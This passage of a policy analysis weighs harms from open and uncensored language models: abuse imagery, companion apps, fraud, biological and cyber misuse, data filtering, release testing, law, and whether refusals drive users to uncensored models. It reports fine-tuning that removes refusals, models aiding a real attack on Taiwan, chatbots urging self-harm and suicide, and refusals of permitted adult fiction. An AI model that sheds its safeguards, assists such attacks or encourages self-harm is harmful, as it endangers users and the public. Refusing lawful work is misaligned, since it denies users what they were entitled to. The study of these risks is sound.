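The researchers didn't talk to these characters, and their total counts a character that nobody used the same as one with 74,000 chats. Graphika also doesn't say how many of the characters ran on open models. Some character cards recommended the closed model GPT-4, and at least one also listed two open models, Mixtral and Goliath. Open language models have some role, since erotic scenarios about children also turned up on exposed llama.cpp servers, but nobody knows how large that role is.

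A wholly invented story has no identifiable victim, so this part of the case depends on whether such stories lead to abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation fears that they make abuse seem normal. It cites a survey by a Finnish group, Protect Children, in which 44% of 5,171 respondents said that viewing abuse images had made them think about seeking contact with a child. In the same survey, 37% said they had gone on to seek such contact. The survey is weak evidence about text, because it concerned images and can't show whether viewing them caused the behaviour. It also doesn't support the hope that artificial material will keep offenders away from children.

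Text and images are becoming harder to separate. *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* (Hardy, 2025) announced the charity's first discovery of abuse images linked directly to chatbots, on a site where users acted out sexual scenes with child characters. The charity's analysts handled 17 reports about the site in two months. They had no legal power to test whether the chatbots had generated the images, and they don't say which language model the site used.

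### Sexual content about real people

"Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. In South Korea in 2024, people shared thousands of sexual deepfakes through Telegram groups linked to more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. Over 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers. Thorn, an American child-protection group, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for a 2025 study, and about one in 17 said someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

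These are also image tools, and not all of them are open. The Internet Watch Foundation cites a *Guardian* report of a study which estimated that Grok, a closed service, generated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. An offender who wants secrecy may prefer an open model, but a schoolboy who wants to humiliate a classmate will probably use whatever app is easiest.

Language models can write sexual stories about a neighbour or imitate a celebrity in a chat. Graphika found sexual characters based on real people, including a teenage version of an actress. Nobody has counted these cases, and the people depicted may never learn of them. The great majority of the documented harm from sexual depictions of real people comes from pictures.

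### Young people and companion apps

Companion apps are this view's best example of a common harm involving language models, because so many young people use them. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in November, in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. A survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that a similar share had an AI companion. Most of those who had one found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026).

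Using an AI companion is not harmful in itself. About 93% of Gallup's respondents had at least one strong friendship in person, and in most countries young people gave their AI companionship a middling rating. The 33% also includes adults aged 18 to 22, and Gault doesn't report which models or apps they used. The figure could include both someone who confides in ChatGPT and someone with an AI romantic partner on a site that runs an open model.

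Sexual content and encouragement of self-harm are more serious. A Character.AI chatbot asked sexual questions of a tester posing as a 15-year-old girl, according to a news report cited by the Internet Watch Foundation. Graphika found characters on the same site that urged users to starve themselves. Its analysts easily got similar responses from leading general-purpose chatbots, so the problem isn't limited to character sites.

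Families have also sued chatbot companies. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes lawsuits alleging that chatbots encouraged users to withdraw from other people and, in some cases, supported their plans for suicide. These are allegations, but they concern particular people and detailed transcripts, which courts can examine. The lawsuits are not mainly evidence about open models. The best-known case concerns a boy who died in February 2024, when Character.AI still built its own models.

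Character.AI has since switched to open models, but it still controls its app, so it can check ages, remove characters and end conversations whether or not anyone else can download the model.

### Emotional dependence

People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness in the Gallup survey. The researchers say their data can't show whether lonely people seek out AI companions, companions make people lonelier, or something else causes both. However, *New youth study points beyond phones*, an article on the local news site FingerLakes1, reports that an international study linked young people's wellbeing more closely to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to their online habits.

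A Virginia legislative commission's *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (Virginia Division of Legislative Services, 2026) finds documented emotional harms among both adults and minors, but only limited scientific evidence on how minors use chatbots. The harms generally arose when people turned to a chatbot for intimacy or mental health support. According to the report, distinguishing apps sold as companions from general chatbots used in the same way is not useful for policy.

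That is a good reason not to limit rules to companion apps or to open models. But the evidence for dependence is weaker than the evidence for abuse images, because it consists of individual tragedies and one-time surveys. A study that followed the same users for several years would be more informative than another count of how many people have an AI companion.

### Fraud

A language model can write a convincing fake message from a bank, or help one criminal run dozens of romance scams at once. Victims often lose a lot of money, and they seldom know whether a model wrote the messages, let alone which one.

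Criminals have used both open and closed models. In 2023 a seller advertised a chatbot called WormGPT to fraudsters and said it ran on GPT-J, the same open model that NovelAI used for Sigurd. OpenAI has also closed ChatGPT accounts that it linked to scams. 10a Labs counted uncensored applications but gave no separate figure for fraud, so its count is of little use here.

Refusals are also a poor defence against fraud. A fake message about a missed payment can be word for word the same as a real one, so a model cannot distinguish them. Banks, phone companies and dating sites can see suspicious payments and accounts, which probably makes them better placed to stop a scam than the model's developer.

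### Lawful adult fiction

Wanting to prevent these harms is consistent with allowing adult fiction. A story about invented adults doesn't expose or deceive anyone, and its reader has chosen to read it. Bookshops sell similar stories in print. The main remaining risk is that children will read these stories, and age limits address that directly. Many people who use these services for erotica accept an age limit. Graphika observed members of Reddit communities for adult roleplay agreeing that under-18s shouldn't be on platforms with explicit content.

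Some critics think pornography does harm even if everyone involved is a consenting adult. The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon has argued that it subordinates women as a group. The ordinance that she and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted in 1983 applied to words as well as pictures. American courts struck down Indianapolis's version for violating free speech, but the argument about harm doesn't depend on that ruling. On this view, a chatbot that plays a woman who always complies could teach its users to expect the same from real women.

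Other critics object that chatbot fiction, unlike a novel, adapts to its reader and encourages them to come back. The Internet Watch Foundation warns that companion chatbots may steer users towards sexual conversation that they didn't ask for. Enforcement is also a problem, because some creators call a character an adult but portray it as a child, and an exemption for adult fiction could protect them.

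These last two objections justify rules about steering and about how characters really appear, but they don't show that an adult who chooses an explicit story comes to harm. MacKinnon's argument would justify wider limits if it were correct, but nobody has measured how erotic chatbots affect the way people treat women. On the present evidence, an age limit seems enough for fiction about adults, provided that services enforce the ban on sexual content about children. The drawback of age checks is that readers may have to identify themselves to a company that also stores their sexual fantasies.

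### What hosts, hubs and apps can do

Hosts can act on individual requests because they see them. A second model can read each prompt and reply, block sexual content about children and pass serious cases to a human reviewer. It needs to follow the whole conversation, since one that starts innocently can lead to such content later. OpenRouter already screens for possible child sexual abuse material. A filter this narrow should make fewer mistakes than one that blocks all erotica, although AI Dungeon's filter, which also had a narrow aim, wrongly flagged a mother's hug.

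Model hubs can refuse to distribute models made to produce abusive content. Civitai, a hub for image models, banned depictions of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. A hub could also restrict many uncensored language models by acting against the few accounts that publish most of the copies. Deciding which models to restrict would be harder, because the same model can write lawful erotica or a sexual story about a child.

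Testing is also difficult, because anyone who checks whether an image model can produce abuse material risks committing a crime by producing some. According to the UK government, the new British law lets ministers authorise suitable organisations to possess such models for testing.

Apps are the natural place for age checks. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors followed the lawsuits, according to a presentation by Michael Robb of Common Sense Media, which rates media for families. Regulators can push other apps to adopt similar protections. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, sent formal notices to several companion services about how they protect children. Character.AI and Nomi then made or promised improvements to their age checks, and Chai restricted free access to its companions. Chub blocked Australian users or withdrew from the country. This suggests that a regulator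 can influence even services that run on open models, but only within its own borders.

In a British poll that accompanied the Internet Watch Foundation's March 2026 report, 82% of adults said that the government must ensure "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. Respondents didn't have to weigh safety against privacy or lawful adult use, so their support for any particular measure could be much lower.

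### The current law

Britain has gone furthest in banning the tools themselves. The table shows its position after the Crime and Policing Act became law in April 2026. For the EU and American federal law, it shows the position in March 2026, when the Internet Watch Foundation reviewed those laws.

| Subject | UK | EU | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models made to produce child abuse images | A crime to make, adapt, possess or supply one, with up to five years in prison | A proposed crime, still under negotiation | No specific federal crime |
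| Tools for making fake nudes | A crime to make, adapt or supply one | Not on the AI Act's list of banned practices | No federal ban on the tools, but a crime to publish the images |
| Companion chatbots | Some fall outside the Online Safety Act, but ministers can extend it | The AI Act requires openness about the fact that the user is talking to an AI | State laws in California, New York and Washington |

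The British offence on abuse-image generators defines the forbidden output as images, so it doesn't cover a language model adapted to write sexual stories about children. It also doesn't target the developer of the original model. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) includes possession of the tool in the offence on fake nudes, while Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act* mentions only making, adapting and supplying the tool. The Act also requires platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours of a report.

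According to Osborne Clarke, the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if its users can't interact with one another, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it doesn't generate pornography. A companion app that talks a teenager into self-harm could therefore fall outside the Act. Ministers now have the power to extend the Act to such services where they produce illegal content or help people commit serious offences. In July 2026, the government said that chatbots will have to introduce breaks for under-18s, according to MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026).

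In the US, federal prosecutors can charge someone who produces AI-generated images of child sexual abuse under child abuse law if the images show a real child, and under obscenity law if the child is invented. But a district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect private possession of images of invented children. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, of identifiable people without their consent.

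California's SB 243 requires companion services to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to disclose that the companion is an AI. They must also remind minors to take breaks and prevent them from seeing sexually explicit images. New York's law also covers suicidal thoughts and requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human. These duties fall on the service, so they apply whether or not the model behind it is open.

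### The objection about private machines

Opponents argue that none of this stops a person who has already downloaded a model. A host can't filter requests that it never receives, and a program on a home computer won't check the user's age. The objection is strongest for child abuse images, because the offenders who make them choose offline tools to avoid detection.

It is much weaker for the other harms. Teenagers mostly meet companions through apps and websites, and a classmate who wants a fake nude is unlikely to set up an image model at home. Measures that reach only these services could therefore still protect most of the young people at risk. MLex reports that ministers gave a similar reason for not restricting VPNs, which can disguise a user's location. They said the evidence shows that few children use VPNs to get around protections.

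The law can also be enforced on private machines after the fact. Britain's ban on possessing an abuse-image generator lets prosecutors charge someone who never shared a picture, if police find the model while investigating something else. The same Act lets border officers require a person to unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse images. But their quick scan recognises only images already in a police database, so it would miss a newly generated picture and the model that made it. In the United States, the ruling on private possession could make this kind of enforcement harder.

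Another answer is to put safeguards on devices. In September 2026 the British government announced a law that would make technology companies do more to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*, 2026). The law might protect a child's phone, but it wouldn't restrain an adult with a powerful computer.

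Developers could try to make a model incapable of the harm before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from training data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping with weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Sexual text about children is probably closer to the simple kind, since a model that can write about sex and about children can combine the two. This approach therefore doesn't currently offer a good way to stop people from generating such text on their own machines.

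Even the services that regulators can reach may not change quickly. In November 2026 the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited a finding by Ofcom, the British regulator, that children's exposure to harmful content had not changed significantly nine months after the Online Safety Act's child-safety duties began (*The Online Safety Act*, 2026). Nine months is a short time, and the finding covers far more than chatbots, but supporters can't yet point to the Act as proof that such measures work.

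## The case for safeguards against the most severe harms

People who put the most severe harms first think usage shares are a poor guide to safeguards, because one capable person could do more damage than millions of ordinary users. Their other reason is that regulators may not get a second chance after someone deliberately releases a dangerous virus, whereas they can correct a child-safety rule that fails. Developers also can't recall a model's weights if they learn after release that it is dangerous.

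Severe misuse could also be almost invisible in traffic figures. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. OpenRouter processed 790 trillion tokens in October 2026, so an attempt that reached the limit would have been about one eight-millionth of that month's traffic.

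### How a rare use can outweigh a common one

The argument rests on a simple formula:

expected harm = number of uses × chance that a use leads to harm × severity × share the model adds

The last factor reflects marginal risk. It is zero if the person would have done just as much damage with a search engine.

Suppose people have a billion conversations with open models in a year, and that one in ten is a chat with an AI companion and one in a million is a request for help with a dangerous pathogen. All the numbers in the table, including these, are invented.

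| Invented example | Companion chats | Pathogen requests |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations per year | 100 million | 1,000 |
| Chance that one leads to harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| People seriously harmed each time | 1 | 1 million |
| Share the model adds | 50% | 10% |
| Expected harm per year | 500 people | 1,000 people |

The pathogen requests do twice as much expected harm as the companion chats, although the chats are 100,000 times as common. The pathogen requests would lead to about one attack a century, so in nearly every year they would do no actual harm.

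A tenfold error in any of the four factors changes the answer tenfold, but some factors are much easier to estimate than others. Past epidemics give some idea of how many people a pathogen can harm. Nobody has comparable evidence for the chance that a request leads to an attack, so the result depends mostly on a guess. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected harm falls to 10 people a year, and companion chats are 50 times as harmful. If it is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm rises to 100,000 people a year. The two uses are equally harmful at 1 in 200,000, and existing data can't show whether the true chance is higher or lower than that.

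### What logs can say about rare misuse

Reading more conversations is of limited help in ruling out rare misuse. If a researcher checks *n* randomly chosen conversations and finds no case of some kind of misuse, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because, if the true rate is *r*, the chance of finding no cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small and falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3.

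A clean sample of a million conversations puts the rate below about 3 in a million. At that rate, a billion conversations could still include 3,000 cases, three times the number of pathogen requests in the example. The researcher would need three billion clean conversations to lower the limit to one in a billion.

Nobody can read a million conversations, so a program has to do most of the checking. If it misses half the real cases, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, a million conversations will produce about 1,000 false alarms and perhaps three real cases. Someone then has to separate the real cases from harmless ones, such as students asking about viruses.

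The same arithmetic applies to attacks. With 1,000 pathogen requests a year, three years without an attack would rule out only a chance above about 1 in 1,000 that a request leads to one, which is 100 times the chance in the table. The absence of a catastrophe so far is reassuring, but it is compatible with both sides of the argument.

The calculation also covers only the service that the sample came from. Serious offenders have good reason to avoid services that keep logs, and people who make abuse images already advise one another to avoid them. A clean sample from a router therefore puts no upper limit on how common misuse of downloaded weights could be. Nobody has data on how many would-be attackers run models on private machines either, so assuming that there are many would be just as wrong.

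### What an open model adds

Most of the research has focused on the fourth factor in the formula. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the debate should focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond existing tools such as web search. Many studies had shown that an open model could give dangerous information but had not checked whether people could find the same information by searching the web. That July, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. Both judgments were about models far weaker than those of 2026.

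OpenAI used this approach before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they attacked the model. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to train such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero. Then they trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking puzzles.

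The biology version beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's four tests and did worse on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. The hacking version scored below o3, and no model successfully attacked the simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the modified model fell short of OpenAI's "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

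This is a much better test than asking the released model dangerous questions and counting refusals, but OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of the model. They also didn't give rival open models the same treatment, which probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was.

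A more basic problem is that each release becomes part of the standard for the next one. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) then compared another open model with gpt-oss, among others, found it no more capable in biology, and concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to catastrophic risk. Each decision was reasonable, but if ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, the total rises to 2.6 times its original level without anyone having approved a large increase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about this effect, which is also why Wallace and colleagues recommend looking at absolute risk as well.

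### Evidence on biological misuse

Models do very well on written biology tests, but an attacker has to succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices do laboratory work. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading closed models with the filters for dangerous biology questions switched off.

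Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%). Models often gave wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. The result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot in mid-2025 could give a beginner the skills of a virologist.

Models may still help beginners. The trial had only nine successes, so its results were compatible with models making success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. People with models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

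Novices gained far more from models on tasks that required no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised their accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. Together, the two studies suggest that a lack of practical skill was still the main obstacle in 2025. Neither tested trained biologists, who already have that skill and might use a model's advice better.

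Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so they probably now match or exceed the models used in the laboratory trial. But nobody has published a trial of that size with newer models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still lists the marginal risk of openly released models as an unanswered question.

### Evidence on cyberattacks

The evidence is stronger for hacking, because researchers can test an attack on a computer from start to finish. AISI found that the best open models of mid-2026 matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months in 2025. One of those open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, got about 11 steps into a 32-step attack on the simulated company network before it stalled. A full attempt cost an estimated $46, compared with about $85 for comparable closed models. The networks had no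 defenders, so the test was easier than a real attack on a well-protected company.

As of October 2026, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, according to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers get comparable models without safeguards, but half a year is not long for a hospital or a water company to update its software.

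Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could exploit an even shorter gap. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

Refusals offered little protection even before anyone removed them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the model turned down most requests with an openly malicious purpose. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison.

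Attackers are using open models. In August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream described an attack on Taiwan's government, which Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed. The attack reached the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* explains that the operator combined two open-source agent programs, which could run up to eight sub-agents at once. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* attributes the attack to suspected Chinese hackers, but Dream has not linked it to a state or a named group, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

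This case shows that open models can be used in a serious attack, but it gives little evidence of how much they added. Someone able to assemble such a system might have broken in without it, only more slowly. Dream also sells protection against such attacks. Even so, speed matters, and Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports a warning by the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use.

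### Filtering the training data

Since anyone can train refusals out of an open model, people who worry about severe harms would rather the model never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data.

Their filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for a list of terms related to dangerous biology, and passed any document with at least two of them to a small language model. That model judged whether the document was about the dangerous topics or mentioned a pathogen in passing. Both stages together took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search caught, about 8% of the main training set.

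The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology but matched the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

This is the most promising technical result for open models, but it has limits. The 300 million tokens were only about 0.05% of the 550 billion the models had trained on, so a well-funded attacker could retrain them on far more. The models were small by current standards, and the tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for weapons knowledge. Filtering also failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool would. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined retraining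 with such a prompt.

A weaker filter may achieve very little. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved certain biology data. Wallace and colleagues found that the model still did about as well in biology as a similar closed model whose biology data had not been halved.

Filtering is also much harder to apply to hacking, because the knowledge needed to find and fix a flaw in a program is most of what is needed to exploit one. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding ability is useful for both legitimate work and attacks. Removing that ability would make open models unsuitable for coding agents, which are probably their largest use by tokens.

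### Testing and withholding models

Where filtering isn't enough, developers can test a model before release and keep the weights private if the model is too dangerous. Tse and colleagues propose three outcomes. The developer releases the weights if even a maliciously modified copy would pose an acceptable risk. If the risk is higher, the developer starts by giving access to vetted researchers or through a hosted service. If the model crosses a red line, such as posing a serious biological danger, the developer suspends the release. Tse and colleagues argue that open models need stricter limits than closed ones because the developer loses control once the weights are out.

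These proposals have some credibility because Z.AI, which makes open models, helped write them. It had already tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for further safety work and let selected security partners test it. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the weights went online on 28 August. Running the model takes at least 217 gigabytes of memory, which is more than ordinary home computers have, but people can run it on rented computers.

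The delay gave defenders two weeks, and after that Z.AI had no more control than if it had released the weights at once. The episode also shows a weakness in testing before release. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says it has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. On a test of building attacks, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. The company wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Testing GLM-5.2 in June, in the form Z.AI released, would not have shown what further training could achieve with the same base by August. A worst-case test has to include that training, which is expensive, and testers have to guess how far an attacker would take it.

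Some researchers would withhold particular skills instead of whole models. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, supports leaving the most dangerous skills out of widely available models and giving accredited scientists access to those skills after an identity check. This would keep some of the benefit for medicine, but it requires a way to remove skills so that people can't easily restore them.

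### The EU's duties for the most capable models

The EU has made some of this testing compulsory. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle dangerous biology questions, mentions that the EU's AI Act has applied to makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also place models below that threshold in this category. Makers of models in this category must run tests that include deliberate attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

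The duties apply only to the most powerful models, so they don't affect most hobbyists and small companies. But the threshold is based on the computing power used in training, which is a rough measure of danger. DeepSeek-V3, one of the best open models when it came out in December 2024, used about a third of the threshold amount. The Commission's guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as its maker only if the modification takes a lot of computing, normally over a third of what the original training used. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The Act can therefore require a developer to consider what a modified copy might do, but it places no such duty on the person who modifies it.

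### Weak evidence and the cost to ordinary users

Critics of this view say it rests on disasters that have never happened. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds strong evidence that people misuse AI for cyberattacks and fraud, but says the evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of models and expert judgment. Critics also object that the formula lets anyone justify a ban by multiplying a tiny chance by a billion deaths. The best laboratory trial found no significant effect, and restrictions would fall on people who write code, study models or tell stories.

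The criticism of the formula is correct. The formula can't establish that a risk is large if nobody can estimate the chance of an attack, though it can show which measurement is missing. Both the laboratory trial and OpenAI's attack on its own model could have produced alarming results but mostly didn't, so people who favour restrictions should lower their estimates of the risk from those models.

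However, waiting for better evidence has different consequences for open and closed models, because a developer can release withheld weights later but can't take them back once they are released. That is a reason for a short delay for testing when a model is clearly more capable than earlier open ones. It isn't a reason to withhold every model indefinitely, because people lose real benefits in the meantime.

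Safeguards also differ greatly in how much they inconvenience ordinary users. Someone who uses a model for roleplay or invoices would probably never notice that it had little information about dangerous viruses. Biologists would notice, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that indiscriminately suppressing models' abilities in this area would also hold back vaccines and disease monitoring. Withholding a whole model hurts everyone who would have used it, including researchers who need the weights, some of whom work on safety.

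Defenders against hackers would lose a great deal if developers withheld capable open models. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach of its systems in 2026, leading American models declined to help, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that data filters and refusals fail against attackers who control an open model, so defenders should build agents that find the flaws first. This approach works better for hacking than for biology, because a company can patch a program in days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best. Even for hacking, finding and fixing flaws takes time, and withholding a model gives defenders that time only until another developer releases an equally capable one.

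## Whether refusing adult content increases demand for models without safeguards

Some people argue that developers undermine their own safeguards when they block adult fiction. Many people want lawful stories that are sexual or dark. Official models refuse to write some of these stories, so people turn to uncensored models, which also answer requests for help with hacking or weapons. Once they switch, the official models' refusals no longer protect anyone. On this view, developers should keep refusing dangerous requests and sexual content about children, but let adults write any other lawful fiction.

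There is good evidence that many people use AI for sexual or romantic conversations, and that uncensored models comply with far more unsafe requests than ordinary ones. About a tenth of the English conversations in WildChat were sexually explicit. About one in five American adults has used AI to simulate a romantic partner, according to a Brigham Young University institute cited in Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026). It is less clear that refusals make many people switch to uncensored models, or that anyone would be safer if those people had stayed.

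### What defenders of uncensored models want

Eric Hartford makes Dolphin, a popular family of uncensored models. His May 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* gives four reasons for removing refusals. People of different cultures, religions and political parties should be able to have models that reflect their values. Refusals interfere with legitimate uses, such as writing a novel with evil characters or erotic roleplay. People should control the software on their own computers, as they control their toasters. Finally, anyone who wants to build their own rules into a model needs to start from one without someone else's rules.

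Hartford doesn't claim that any of this makes people safer. His case for uncensored models is mainly about freedom, and he accepts that public chatbots should resist explaining how to make bombs. Fiction is only part of one of his four reasons, which also covers people who are merely curious about how to build a bomb. Allowing all lawful fiction would therefore still not give him what he wants.

Some forum users say that visible refusals create a false sense of safety, or that calling refusals "safety" turns open-source developers against more important safeguards. These arguments are plausible, but they are about public trust and don't show how many people switch models.

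Users give different reasons for liking uncensored models. One critic who commented on Hartford's essay dismissed its principles with "we know you just wanna erp", meaning erotic roleplay. But in *THIS MODEL IS UNETHICAL*, a discussion on Hugging Face, people praised an uncensored model for its honesty and for letting users choose their own values. These few comments can't show which reason is most common. The 10a Labs count of published applications can't either, since it probably misses much of the erotica.

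Official models don't always refuse adult content. *OpenAI's NSFW policy*, a post on the discussion site GreaterWrong, says people were already sexting with ChatGPT and ignoring its warnings. A commenter on the post reported that a small DeepSeek model, which people can run at home, went along with an explicit scene in about 13 of 15 attempts. That was one person's informal test, but it suggests that some people can get the fiction they want without an uncensored model.

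### Whether users leave after a refusal

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how refusals affect whether people continue a conversation. A model's output is partly random, so the same model can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Kireyev therefore compared near-identical prompts in the LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat logs, measuring how often people sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. The analysis covered prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky.

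Thirteen combinations of model and user group had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. The drop for the January 2024 version was 9.8 points.

A raw comparison would have exaggerated the effect of refusals. Users of Koala, an open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after other replies. When Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked, the difference shrank to 3 points and was no longer statistically significant. People who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whether or not the model refuses, so a service that looked only at its raw figures could blame refusals for losing users who would have left anyway.

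In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of the non-empty messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. These users tried to get around the refusal, at least at first, instead of leaving.

Kireyev's study is good evidence that refusals sometimes discourage people, but it doesn't measure whether they switch to another model. Someone who stops after a refusal may have given up, opened a new chat or downloaded an uncensored model, and these all look the same in one service's logs. The prompts also covered many kinds of risky request, not just fiction, and many of the users were enthusiasts or testers.

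Other studies measure what people think of refusals. Kireyev cites an analysis by Stefan Pasch of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, in which refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. But voting against a model is much easier than setting up another at home, which takes time and suitable hardware. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment with about 480 people, participants reacted most negatively to direct refusals and least negatively to partial compliance. A developer might therefore keep some users if its model wrote love scenes without the most explicit parts, though people who want those parts could still leave.

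The clearest cases of switching are AI Dungeon and Character.AI, where some users moved to other services after the rules tightened. Not all of them ended up with models that would answer any request. A subscription story service, for example, can run an open model and still block requests for malware. The futurist Tracey Follows told Axios that smaller, more entrepreneurial companies would serve the adult market that large AI companies were avoiding. If so, the effect on safety would depend on those companies' safeguards.

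### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI nearly provided a large test of the argument. Its rules had allowed written erotica in some contexts since February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Futurism's *Delayed Climax* quotes OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, under which only sexual content involving minors is "prohibited" outright. But the models were stricter in practice. People complained in *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on the company's user forum, that ChatGPT still refused things the policy allowed, and a written policy can't keep users from leaving if the model doesn't follow it.

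In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. When critics objected, he said, "We are not the elected moral police of the world." OpenAI postponed the feature to early 2026 and in March shelved it indefinitely.

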